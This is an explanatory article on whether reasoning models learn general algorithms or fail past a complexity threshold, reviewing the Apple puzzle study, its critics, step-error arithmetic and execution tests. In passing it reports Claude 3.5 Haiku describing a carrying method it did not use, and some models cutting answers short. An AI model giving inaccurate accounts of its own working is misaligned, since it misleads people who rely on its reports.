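# Whether reasoning models learn general algorithms or fail past a complexity threshold, and what the answer means for AI forecasts

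## What it would mean for a model to have learned an algorithm

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out extended working before it answers. Early examples were OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" versions of Claude and Gemini. These models score well above older language models on many mathematics and programming tests, but researchers disagree about why. Training may have produced general procedures that keep working as problems get bigger, or a very large stock of familiar solution patterns that eventually no longer apply. The dispute intensified when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of several reasoning models fell to near zero once puzzles passed a certain size.

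That size is the model's complexity threshold for the task. The threshold may be a fixed limit, or it may only be the point at which a small error rate produces enough mistakes to make the model fail. The difference matters to forecasters because an error rate can fall.

### How a reasoning model works

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and outputs new tokens one at a time (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). On each run, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. When the "temperature" setting is zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks at random, favouring the more probable ones.

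A model passes through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits the computation it can do in a single run. A chain of thought, the intermediate text between the question and the final answer, loosens that limit because the model can write down a partial result and use it on the next run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asking them to add up the numbers for a list of those words. Without a chain of thought, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond about six words. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before answering, handled more than 100 words.

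Researchers first obtained chains of thought by prompting models with phrases such as "Let's think step by step" or by showing them worked examples. Reinforcement learning instead trains models to produce them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method used by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The simplest version, R1-Zero, began as a model with no special training in reasoning. For each question, DeepSeek's researchers sampled 16 attempts, each with working and a final answer. A fixed rule then scored each attempt by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running a program against test cases. Attempts also earned a reward for putting the working and the answer in the right format, but none for what the working contained.

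Each attempt's score is then set against the others in its group of 16:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward and A is its "advantage". Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn 0, so the question gives no signal about which attempts to favour.

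During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer and included more passages in which it checked, questioned or revised its earlier steps. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages. The released model, R1, had further training that made its working readable and its answers more helpful. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the general method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and reports that developers often use it.

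We cannot tell from the training method what a model has learned, because the reward depends only on the answer. A sound general procedure and a collection of tricks get the same reward if both answer the training questions correctly.

### Column addition and remembered sums

A general algorithm is a procedure that gives correct answers on every instance of a problem type, whatever its size, given enough time and memory. Column addition is an example. A child who has learned it starts at the right, adds two digits, writes the units, carries the ten if there is one, and moves a column to the left. With only the table of one-digit sums and the rule for carrying, the child can add numbers of any length, given enough paper.

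Someone who has memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 will get the same marks on a test of two-digit sums as someone who knows how to add. More tests at that length won't distinguish them, but a single three-digit sum probably will. Success on instances longer or deeper than any seen in training is called length generalisation, and it is the obvious thing to test. Pattern matching is a looser form of memorisation, in which a model answers based on resemblance to training examples, even when none matches exactly. Its accuracy therefore depends on how familiar an instance is.

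Real models can fall between the two. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, computes 36 + 59 without written working. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92. Another looks up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The model uses a memorized table of one-digit sums, as the child does, but it does not carry the 1. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had carried the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence that it used that method.

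Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, came to a similar view of four other models, which they say use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. It raises the probability of every answer in that range, and many such neurons together produce the right answer. By contrast, Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating it, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* shows that a network can learn an algorithm for addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network on six-digit sums until it was accurate, then identified the algorithms inside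 it.

Another mixture, a general procedure carried out with memorized or heuristic steps, matters more for reasoning models. A model might write out column addition digit by digit in its chain of thought but produce each digit from remembered sums and rough heuristics. The procedure would have no built-in size limit, but it would be only as reliable as its steps.

### Four meanings of "complexity"

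The claim that models fail past a complexity threshold is hard to assess without knowing which kind of complexity increased. "Complexity" can mean at least four things, and a harder puzzle is often more complex in several of these ways at once.

The simplest measure of a puzzle's complexity is the number of steps needed to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023.

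Complexity can also mean the number of choices at each step. Hanoi never allows more than three legal moves, and a simple rule picks the right one. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each turn in between uses the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. In River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The solver has to choose who gets into the boat, and a bad choice may not show up until some crossings later.

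Formal computational difficulty is different again. It describes how quickly the time or memory required by the best possible procedure grows as the problem gets larger. It concerns large problems, so we can infer little from it about a puzzle with three pairs of people.

Finally there is rarity in the training data. A short problem can be hard for a model because it has met few like it.

The Apple results show why it is a mistake to treat these as the same thing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode on, solved five-disk Hanoi almost every time, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, so the number of steps cannot explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues doubt that branching explains it either, since an 11-move crossing has a far smaller search space than the 255-move Hanoi puzzles where the model began to fail. They suspect that larger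 River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. The search-space argument is weaker than it looks, because a solver that knows the simple rule for Hanoi doesn't search. The suspicion about rarity is reasonable, but they did not examine the training data. They use puzzle size mainly to compare a model's results on easier and harder versions of the same puzzle, which is safer than using it to compare different puzzles.

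### Four explanations of failure

If a model's accuracy really does drop to near zero past some problem size, there are several possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The model may be unable to represent the procedure, meaning that no setting of its weights would carry it out with the computation available. In that case, more training would not help, but a different design or more room for written working might. The six-word ceiling in the addition test looks like this kind of limit. But Sinha and colleagues point out that a list of numbers can in theory be summed in parallel, so the ceiling may be a limit of current models rather than of their design.

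A second possibility is that suitable weights exist but training didn't produce them, and the model instead learned a narrower method that happens to work on small cases. More varied training, or a reward that the narrower method doesn't earn, could change this.

A model may also have learned the procedure but make mistakes while carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues separate planning, deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, carrying them out. They argue that the Apple failures are failures of execution, because the models follow a correct plan for many moves before going wrong. This is plausible, but we would also expect correct early moves from a model that had memorised solutions to smaller puzzles and was trying to extend them.

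The last possibility is that the model stops early. It may abbreviate, give up or settle on an answer while it still has room to continue, and a half-finished list of moves scores zero even if every move in it is right. Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote less reasoning as they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed, mostly with plenty of their token allowance left. The cause could be a learned habit of keeping answers short or the lack of any useful way to go on, and we can't tell which from the token count alone.

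### How a steady error rate produces a cliff

Execution slips are the easiest of these explanations to underestimate, because a small, steady error rate can look exactly like a sudden loss of ability.

Let p be the model's step accuracy, the probability that it carries out one step correctly. If the steps are independent, two in a row succeed with probability p × p, and a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. To find the length H that the model completes at a chosen success rate s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

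H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a 69-step task about half the time, and raising its step accuracy to 99.9% extends that length to 693 steps. When step accuracy is close to 100%, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. The time horizon is a related measure that uses the time a skilled human would need for a task instead of the number of steps.

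Now apply this to the Tower of Hanoi, where a single wrong move counts as failure.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | under 0.01% | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 1.7% |

On a chart of success against number of disks, the model with 99% step accuracy seems competent at five disks and incapable at nine, though the model itself is the same. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the probability of success, so a probability of 0.28 at seven disks falls to about 0.006 at nine. The chart also makes progress look small, because a model with a tenth of the errors can carry out ten times as many moves but gets only about three disks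 further before it fails.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that any error rate above zero eventually ruins a long enough task. He headed one slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues emphasize that once step accuracy is high, a tiny improvement greatly lengthens the task a model can complete. Both are right about the mathematics, but they disagree about how far the error rate can fall, which the formula doesn't determine.

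It also rests on three assumptions that real models can break. The first is that steps succeed or fail independently. If a model instead has good attempts and bad ones, with 99.9% step accuracy in half and 98.1% in the other half, the average is still 99%, but success at eight disks rises from 8% to about 39% because most of the good attempts succeed.

The second assumption is that the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues, who offer the formula only as an illustration, found in their own experiments that step accuracy declined as a task went on, which makes a cliff steeper. The third is that the model never corrects a mistake, though self-reflection is supposed to let it do so. A model that makes mistakes on 1% of moves but corrects nine in ten of them would perform like the one in the right-hand column of the table.

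The errors also don't have to come from random token sampling. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes that randomness, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This is evidence against sampling as the cause, but the network itself may still give the wrong move in a small share of positions.

Under the constant-rate account, a model that gets 99% of moves right should make its first wrong move at about move 100 on average, whether the puzzle has ten disks or twelve. A plain accuracy score cannot test this prediction.

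## Puzzle tests: the Apple study and the replies to it

Shojaee and colleagues recorded where each answer first went wrong, so their figures can be used to roughly test this prediction. They published the Apple study in June 2025 and revised it that November, after critics had blamed some of the failures on the design of the tests. The critics were right about part of one puzzle. Test design doesn't explain most of the other failures, and a small, steady error rate doesn't seem to explain them either.

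### The puzzles and the procedure

The researchers turned to puzzles because they couldn't interpret their results on mathematics tests. They had compared reasoning models with counterparts that answer without extended working, giving both the same total number of tokens. Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The two kinds of model scored about the same on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. This pattern could mean that extended working helps more on harder problems, or that some of the older problems may have been in the models' training data. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was no harder, but the models scored lower, which fits the second explanation better.

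Puzzles that come in many sizes avoid part of this difficulty, because the rules stay the same as the puzzle grows and a program can check every move. Shojaee and colleagues chose four such puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2^N − 1 moves (255 for 8 disks) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves (24 for N = 4) |
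| River Crossing | Take N pairs of actors and agents across a river | Roughly proportional to N (11 crossings for 3 pairs in a two-seat boat) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from one set of stacks into another | Roughly proportional to N |

In Checker Jumping, a checker may slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour, but may never move backward. In Blocks World, only the top block of a stack can move. In River Crossing, the boat cannot cross empty, and the rule about agents applies on board as well as on the banks. The researchers gave the boat two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger groups.

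These puzzles don't remove the problem of familiarity. The Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues say the training data probably includes standard programs for solving all four puzzles.

Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended working. The researchers chose these models because they could read their thinking, whereas OpenAI hides its models' thinking. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They drew 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and discarded responses in the wrong format.

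A simulator then replayed each answer, which counted as correct if every move was legal and the final position matched the goal, even if a shorter solution existed. With 25 samples, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, so a zero doesn't prove that success was impossible.

### Results as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds failed almost every time, however many tokens they had, so extended reasoning raised the complexity threshold but did not remove it.

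Accuracy fell more steeply in Tower of Hanoi than in Blocks World, so "collapse" describes the Hanoi result better. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of attempts and the nine-disk version in none. In Blocks World it succeeded in 44.1% of attempts with four blocks, and its accuracy didn't reach zero until 30 blocks.

The researchers also searched Claude's thinking for complete candidate solutions and ran each through the simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. In one transcript, it solved a two-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes three moves, and then went over the same solution six more times. With four to seven disks, later candidates tended to be slightly better than earlier ones. With eight or more disks, almost none were correct.

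A transcript of a River Crossing puzzle with only two pairs shows how self-reflection can fail. Claude rejected three legal moves because it thought they broke the rule about agents. It then missed a real violation, declared its solution correct and submitted it. This kind of checking can't reduce the error rate much, because the model misapplied the rule both when solving the puzzle and when checking its solution.

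In the November revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They added the temperature-zero runs, more figures on first errors, a second test in which they gave models an algorithm, and replies to five criticisms. They kept their conclusion that the models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

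### Whether the answers were simply too long

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the models understood the Tower of Hanoi but declined to write out hundreds or thousands of moves.

Alex Lawsen wrote his comment with Claude Opus, which he credits with most of the writing, and many people shared it as a serious refutation of the Apple study. He later said he had intended it as "obvious satire", in a post reproduced in Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*. The Decoder reported that he called it a joke filled with errors. *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus's defence of the Apple study, dismissed it on similar grounds. Some of its objections are nevertheless sound and deserve an answer.

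The evidence that models shorten their answers on purpose came from a Twitter user who had repeated the Hanoi test. One model's output included the sentence "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen argued that an automatic grader would mark this as a failure of reasoning when the model had only stopped writing.

Lawsen first supported the argument with a calculation that he later corrected. The Apple prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking. Lawsen took this to mean that a model would rewrite its growing list at every step. Token use would then rise with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that on large puzzles, models instead go straight to the final list.

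Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so one list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens for 8 disks and about 41,000 for 12. The token budget therefore allows 12 disks if the model writes the list once, or 11 if it writes the list in both its thinking and its answer, as the prompt required. Eight disks fit easily either way. Lawsen accepted that the models failed well before the limit and argued instead that they stop sooner than they need to.

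Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first errors come too early for shortened answers to explain them. With eight disks, the first bad move typically came near move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came near move 100 of 1,023. Some models may still have shortened some answers, and the format filter may have discarded some of those, but cutting a correct list short doesn't by itself put an illegal move near the start.

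It could do so indirectly if the prospect of a long answer also makes a model work less carefully. One reason to consider this is that the models spent more tokens as the puzzles grew, but then spent fewer near the point of collapse. Shojaee and colleagues call this reversal a scaling limit on reasoning effort. They described the pattern as consistent across three models in the original version, and as common to most of the experiments in the revision.

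Lawsen's corrected account suggests a more ordinary cause. If a model drafts the full list in its thinking for five disks but skips the draft for nine, its thinking gets shorter and it has nothing to check before it answers. The decline in thinking would then be a cause of the errors, and a developer might be able to correct it through training. Token counts can't confirm this, but it would also fit Apple's finding that, on puzzles past the threshold, models without extended working sometimes got further before their first error than the reasoning models did.

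Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of three to ten disks, with ten trials per setting. They asked for only the next few moves at a time, then started a new prompt from the resulting position. Although no single answer had to be long, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

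This is good evidence that output length wasn't the main problem, at least for Gemini, but weaker evidence of a limit on reasoning. Ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The model also needed as many correct moves as before, so a constant error rate per move would produce the same sharp drop in accuracy. And with each new prompt, it had to work out the next moves from a half-finished position, which may be harder than continuing its own list.

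The same researchers then had two copies of the model take turns, each proposing a few moves and passing them to the other. The pair began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without reaching the goal, and they kept using tokens at a high rate. This was a failure of planning, but the turn-taking must be partly responsible, because a single copy did better on the same puzzles.

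### Crossings that nobody could make

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is correct. The puzzle can be solved for at most three pairs with a two-seat boat and five pairs with a three-seat boat. With four or more seats, it can be solved for any number of pairs. Shojaee and colleagues gave models six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, then marked them wrong for failing to solve the puzzle.

The Apple researchers removed the impossible puzzles from the revision. In their reply, they say that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which understates the problem, since the puzzle has no solution at that size. But they also argue that the main finding survives, because the models had already lost most of their accuracy at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule at about the fourth crossing. The impossible puzzles made the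 River Crossing results look worse than they were, but they can't explain the failures at three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles, with two to 100 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat or four-seat boats, whatever the number of pairs, and it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. It used the most tokens and failed most often with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, and five pairs was the worst case.

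The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because once a model has found the method, it only has to repeat it. The boat's four seats hold two complete pairs, so one pair can take another across, return together and collect the next. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule about agents is never broken. This method moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings.

Even so, a model with a high error rate couldn't repeat a method nearly 200 times without a slip. Gemini failed at eight-disk Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, so the number of moves is unlikely to explain the whole difference. To continue the ferry pattern, the solver needs to know little more than which pair comes next, while in Hanoi it must know where every disk is, because the next move depends on the position. A model's accuracy per step may therefore be much higher on one puzzle than on another, and a threshold measured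 in moves on one puzzle won't carry over to the other.

With five pairs and three seats, few sequences of crossings work and there is no such easy pattern. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to a known effect in search problems, where the hardest cases lie near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable ones. The comparison is reasonable, but they wrongly say that the puzzle gets easier again with more than five pairs in a three-seat boat because there are more solutions. By their own condition, those cases have no solutions, though adding a fourth seat does make the puzzle easier.

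These results also complicate Apple's suggestion that models fail at River Crossing because the web has few large examples. Examples with 100 pairs are presumably even scarcer than examples with five. If familiarity explains Gemini's success, Gemini must have learned the ferry method, which works for any number of pairs. Applying it to 100 pairs would be a modest case of length generalisation.

Blocks World had a milder fault, which Lawsen also noticed. The prompt's instructions were to find the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. A solver can find a reasonably short solution in time proportional to the number of blocks, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows. A model that followed its instructions may have put its effort into proving that a solution was the shortest when any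 valid solution would have earned full marks. The five replies in the revision don't address this point. Running the test again without the word "minimum" would show how much the wording mattered.

### Knowing the algorithm and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked models to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi by writing a Lua function that prints the moves. The solution has 32,767 moves. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens each. He gives no counts, and he says his budget didn't allow enough trials for a statistically strong result.

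Shojaee and colleagues object that writing a program is weak evidence of reasoning, since models have probably seen standard programs for these puzzles. That is a fair reason not to credit the models with discovering the recursion. But a model that can write the correct program has the algorithm in some usable form, even if it remembered it from a textbook. When the same model can't list the moves for nine disks, it fails because it can't reliably carry out the algorithm in text.

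One of Apple's own experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers added pseudocode for the recursive Hanoi algorithm to the prompt: move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, then move the N − 1 disks on top of it. They expected this to help, because following a method should take much less computation than finding one. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

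Shojaee and colleagues read the result as a failure to execute logical steps. Critics replied that the models already knew the algorithm, so they had nothing to gain from seeing it again. Both can be right, because if a model knows the method and still fails, execution is the problem. But the critics' point explains why the pseudocode didn't help, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that models ignore instructions or can't use an algorithm they are given.

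For the revision, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which they considered less familiar, and again found that providing pseudocode brought no meaningful improvement. The pseudocode describes a backtracking search, which tries a legal move, continues from there, and goes back to try another if no solution turns up. A computer can run this easily, but a model working in text would have to write down position after position, including dead ends, and keep track of where to return to. The result would be strong evidence if the pseudocode had told the models which move to make, but the model still has to find the solution, so the experiment doesn't separate finding a solution from executing it.

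The Hanoi pseudocode is better in this respect because it determines every move, but it isn't easy to follow in text. For eight disks, the procedure calls itself to a depth of eight, and the model must track which calls it has finished and which pegs have swapped roles. The rule described earlier, in which the smallest disk moves every other turn, needs far less bookkeeping. Giving models that rule would have been a cleaner test of whether they can follow steps.

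### What the first errors reveal

If a model knows the method and makes errors at a steady rate, the position of its first error on one puzzle size should predict its accuracy on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on typically made its first error around move 100 of the ten-disk puzzle, yet it almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle.

The p^n rule from the previous section predicts the second figure from the first. If "around move 100" is the average position of the first error, the error rate is 1% per move and Claude should have solved the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time. If it is the median, the rate is about 0.7% and the prediction is 81%. The next table does the same for the eight-disk figure, which Shojaee and colleagues give as about 40 in one place and about 50 in another.

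| Typical first error | Predicted five-disk success if this is the average | Predicted five-disk success if this is the median |
|---|---|---|
| Move 40 | 46% | 58% |
| Move 50 | 53% | 65% |
| Move 100 | 73% | 81% |

None of these rates is close to perfect. Even at 81%, the chance of solving all 25 samples is about one in 200. If errors were frequent enough to stop the longer runs where they stopped, they would also have spoiled many of the five-disk runs, so a single error rate can't fit both results.

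The error rate must have been lower in the five-disk puzzle than in the longer runs, even if a model has good attempts and bad ones. If bad attempts were common enough to ruin nearly every eight-disk run, they should have ruined some of the five-disk runs too.

This could happen if errors become more frequent as a run goes on, as Sinha and colleagues found in their experiments. Claude could then be almost flawless for 31 moves and still go wrong around move 100. The eight-disk figure is harder to explain this way. Shojaee and colleagues also report that models solved Hanoi puzzles of roughly 100 moves more than half the time. If a steady error rate typically stopped runs at move 40, only 8% to 18% of them would get through 100 moves. If the figures describe the same model, adding a disk made even the early moves less reliable.

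There are several possible reasons. More disks give the model more to keep track of at every move. It may have memorised solutions to small puzzles, which are common in textbooks, but have to work out the larger ones. Or it may stop drafting and checking once the answer looks long. Memorisation would support Apple's view that the ability doesn't generalise, but if the model stops drafting and checking, different training might still improve its results.

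The researchers point to a different pattern, in which a model sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. They argue that a model which had learned the algorithm would be more consistent. But individual runs vary widely even at a steady error rate. At 1% per move, about 40% of runs fail within the first 50 moves and 37% get past move 100, whatever the number of disks. This pattern is therefore not evidence against a steady error rate, although the near-perfect results at five disks are.

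The temperature-zero runs, in which DeepSeek-R1 collapsed one disk earlier, are weaker evidence than they appear. The eight-disk puzzle has only one starting position, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so Shojaee and colleagues' repeated runs were in effect a single attempt. A model with an 18.2% success rate would fail a single attempt about four times in five. The runs do show that turning off sampling doesn't prevent the collapse.

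These figures are too coarse to show how the error rate changes with puzzle size. The researchers don't say whether a "typical" first error is an average or a median, and they don't tie the eight-disk figure to a particular model. The simulator also detects only illegal moves. A model can make a legal move that leads away from the solution and continue for some time before it breaks a rule, so its first mistake may have come well before move 40. That would further widen the gap between five disks and eight.

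## Execution tests: known plans, long tasks and outside tools

In the Apple study, a wrong move could come from a bad plan or from a mistake in carrying out a good one. In an execution test, researchers rule out the first cause by giving the model the plan and all the information it needs. They then count how many steps it completes before it makes a mistake. Failure on such a test is a failure of execution, but success doesn't show that the model could have found the plan itself.

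### A running sum, one word at a time

Sinha and colleagues turned their dictionary task, described earlier, into a conversation. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number (between −99 and 99), adds it to the running total and reports the result. The word serves as the plan for that turn because it determines which number to look up. The dictionary stays in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to remember the numbers from training.

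One study tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, telling them to answer without writing out their working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones could do a single step reliably.

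The accuracy of individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just the effect of one early mistake on every later total.

### Planted errors

The decline had two likely causes. The growing length of the conversation might have made the models less accurate, or their earlier mistakes might have led them to make more. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

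When all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. Smaller models still lost accuracy, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed close to perfect. As the researchers planted more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier answers contain them. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next token, since the most likely continuation of a record full of errors may be another error.

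Self-conditioning is a limited explanation for failures on the Apple puzzles, because it requires an earlier mistake and a single illegal move was enough to fail an attempt. That earlier mistake could still have been an error in a draft or a legal move in the wrong direction.

The effect also disappeared when the researchers turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern. It may also help that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. The models' thinking did not refer back to their previous answers, which suggests that they ignored old mistakes without having to spot them.

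Asking models to check their work was much less effective. When told to verify the previous total before each update, Gemma3 models with a chain of thought improved at first, but the checking used up their context and they collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped Gemma3-12B considerably, but this works only because a running sum depends on nothing earlier than the last total.

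Something similar may happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts on three tests of AI agents and looked for cases where an agent's earlier errors had led to more. They found this in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 33% in the shopping test WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The figures are rough because the researchers had to judge the cases by hand, and an agent may repeat itself simply because it can't find a better action.

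### How many steps fit in one answer

For the single-answer version of the task, Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Models answering without written working | 6 or fewer |

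If errors came at a steady rate, GPT-5 would make about one per 10,000 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540. All of these models date from 2025, and their error rates already differ widely.

The researchers' caveat that a list can in theory be summed in parallel also applies to these figures, so GPT-5 may not have carried out 2,176 steps that each depended on the one before. A future model might also learn to add long lists without writing anything down. The turn-by-turn test doesn't have this weakness, because the words arrive one at a time.

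As a further check, they replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices and asked for the product. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, and computer scientists generally believe this problem has no comparable shortcut. Without written working, no model could multiply even two matrices. Thinking also made a substantial difference here, so its benefit isn't limited to addition.

### Why another study puts the limit at about 30 steps

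*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports far lower figures. Across twelve models, unaided accuracy fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. The study didn't include GPT-5, which explains why no result approaches 2,176, but both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. It reached 29 steps at 50% accuracy in this study and more than 100 at 80% in the other. These figures understate the gap, because 50% is the easier standard. At a constant error rate per step, a model that manages 100 steps at 80% accuracy would manage about 310 at 50%.

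The main task, by contrast, tests planning as well as execution. The model receives a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and must find a sequence of swaps between neighbours that puts the list into a target order. The number of steps is the smallest number of swaps needed. A program applies the model's swaps and checks the final order.

The planning is easy for a solver that knows to swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target. Each such swap brings the list one swap closer to the target, so repeating this gives a shortest solution. But the prompt doesn't mention this method. Telling models how many swaps the shortest solution needed raised their accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, far too little to remove the decline.

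Planning can't be the whole explanation, because models also make errors on four other synthetic tasks whose steps are laid out in advance: following a simple state machine, doing a chain of arithmetic, evaluating a logic circuit and tracing a short program. GPT-4o, which doesn't do extended reasoning, fell to 50% accuracy at 19 to 24 steps on these tasks. The study doesn't give such thresholds for reasoning models, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 got fewer than half of the problems right in each task.

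Step size probably explains some of the remaining gap. A step in the running sum changes one number, while a swap requires the model to copy out up to 16 items with two of them exchanged. In a sample of failed answers from all the tasks, the most common error, at 35%, was putting an item in the wrong position. A model can also check a sum by regrouping the numbers and adding them again, but this kind of check is harder when operations must happen in order.

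The settings may have lowered the scores too. OpenAI's reasoning models ran at medium effort, and the researchers call the resulting thresholds lower bounds. They also capped visible output at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest answers. This evidence doesn't show how much each difference contributes. Running the same models on both tasks with the same settings, and with the rule for swapping in the prompt, would help to find out.

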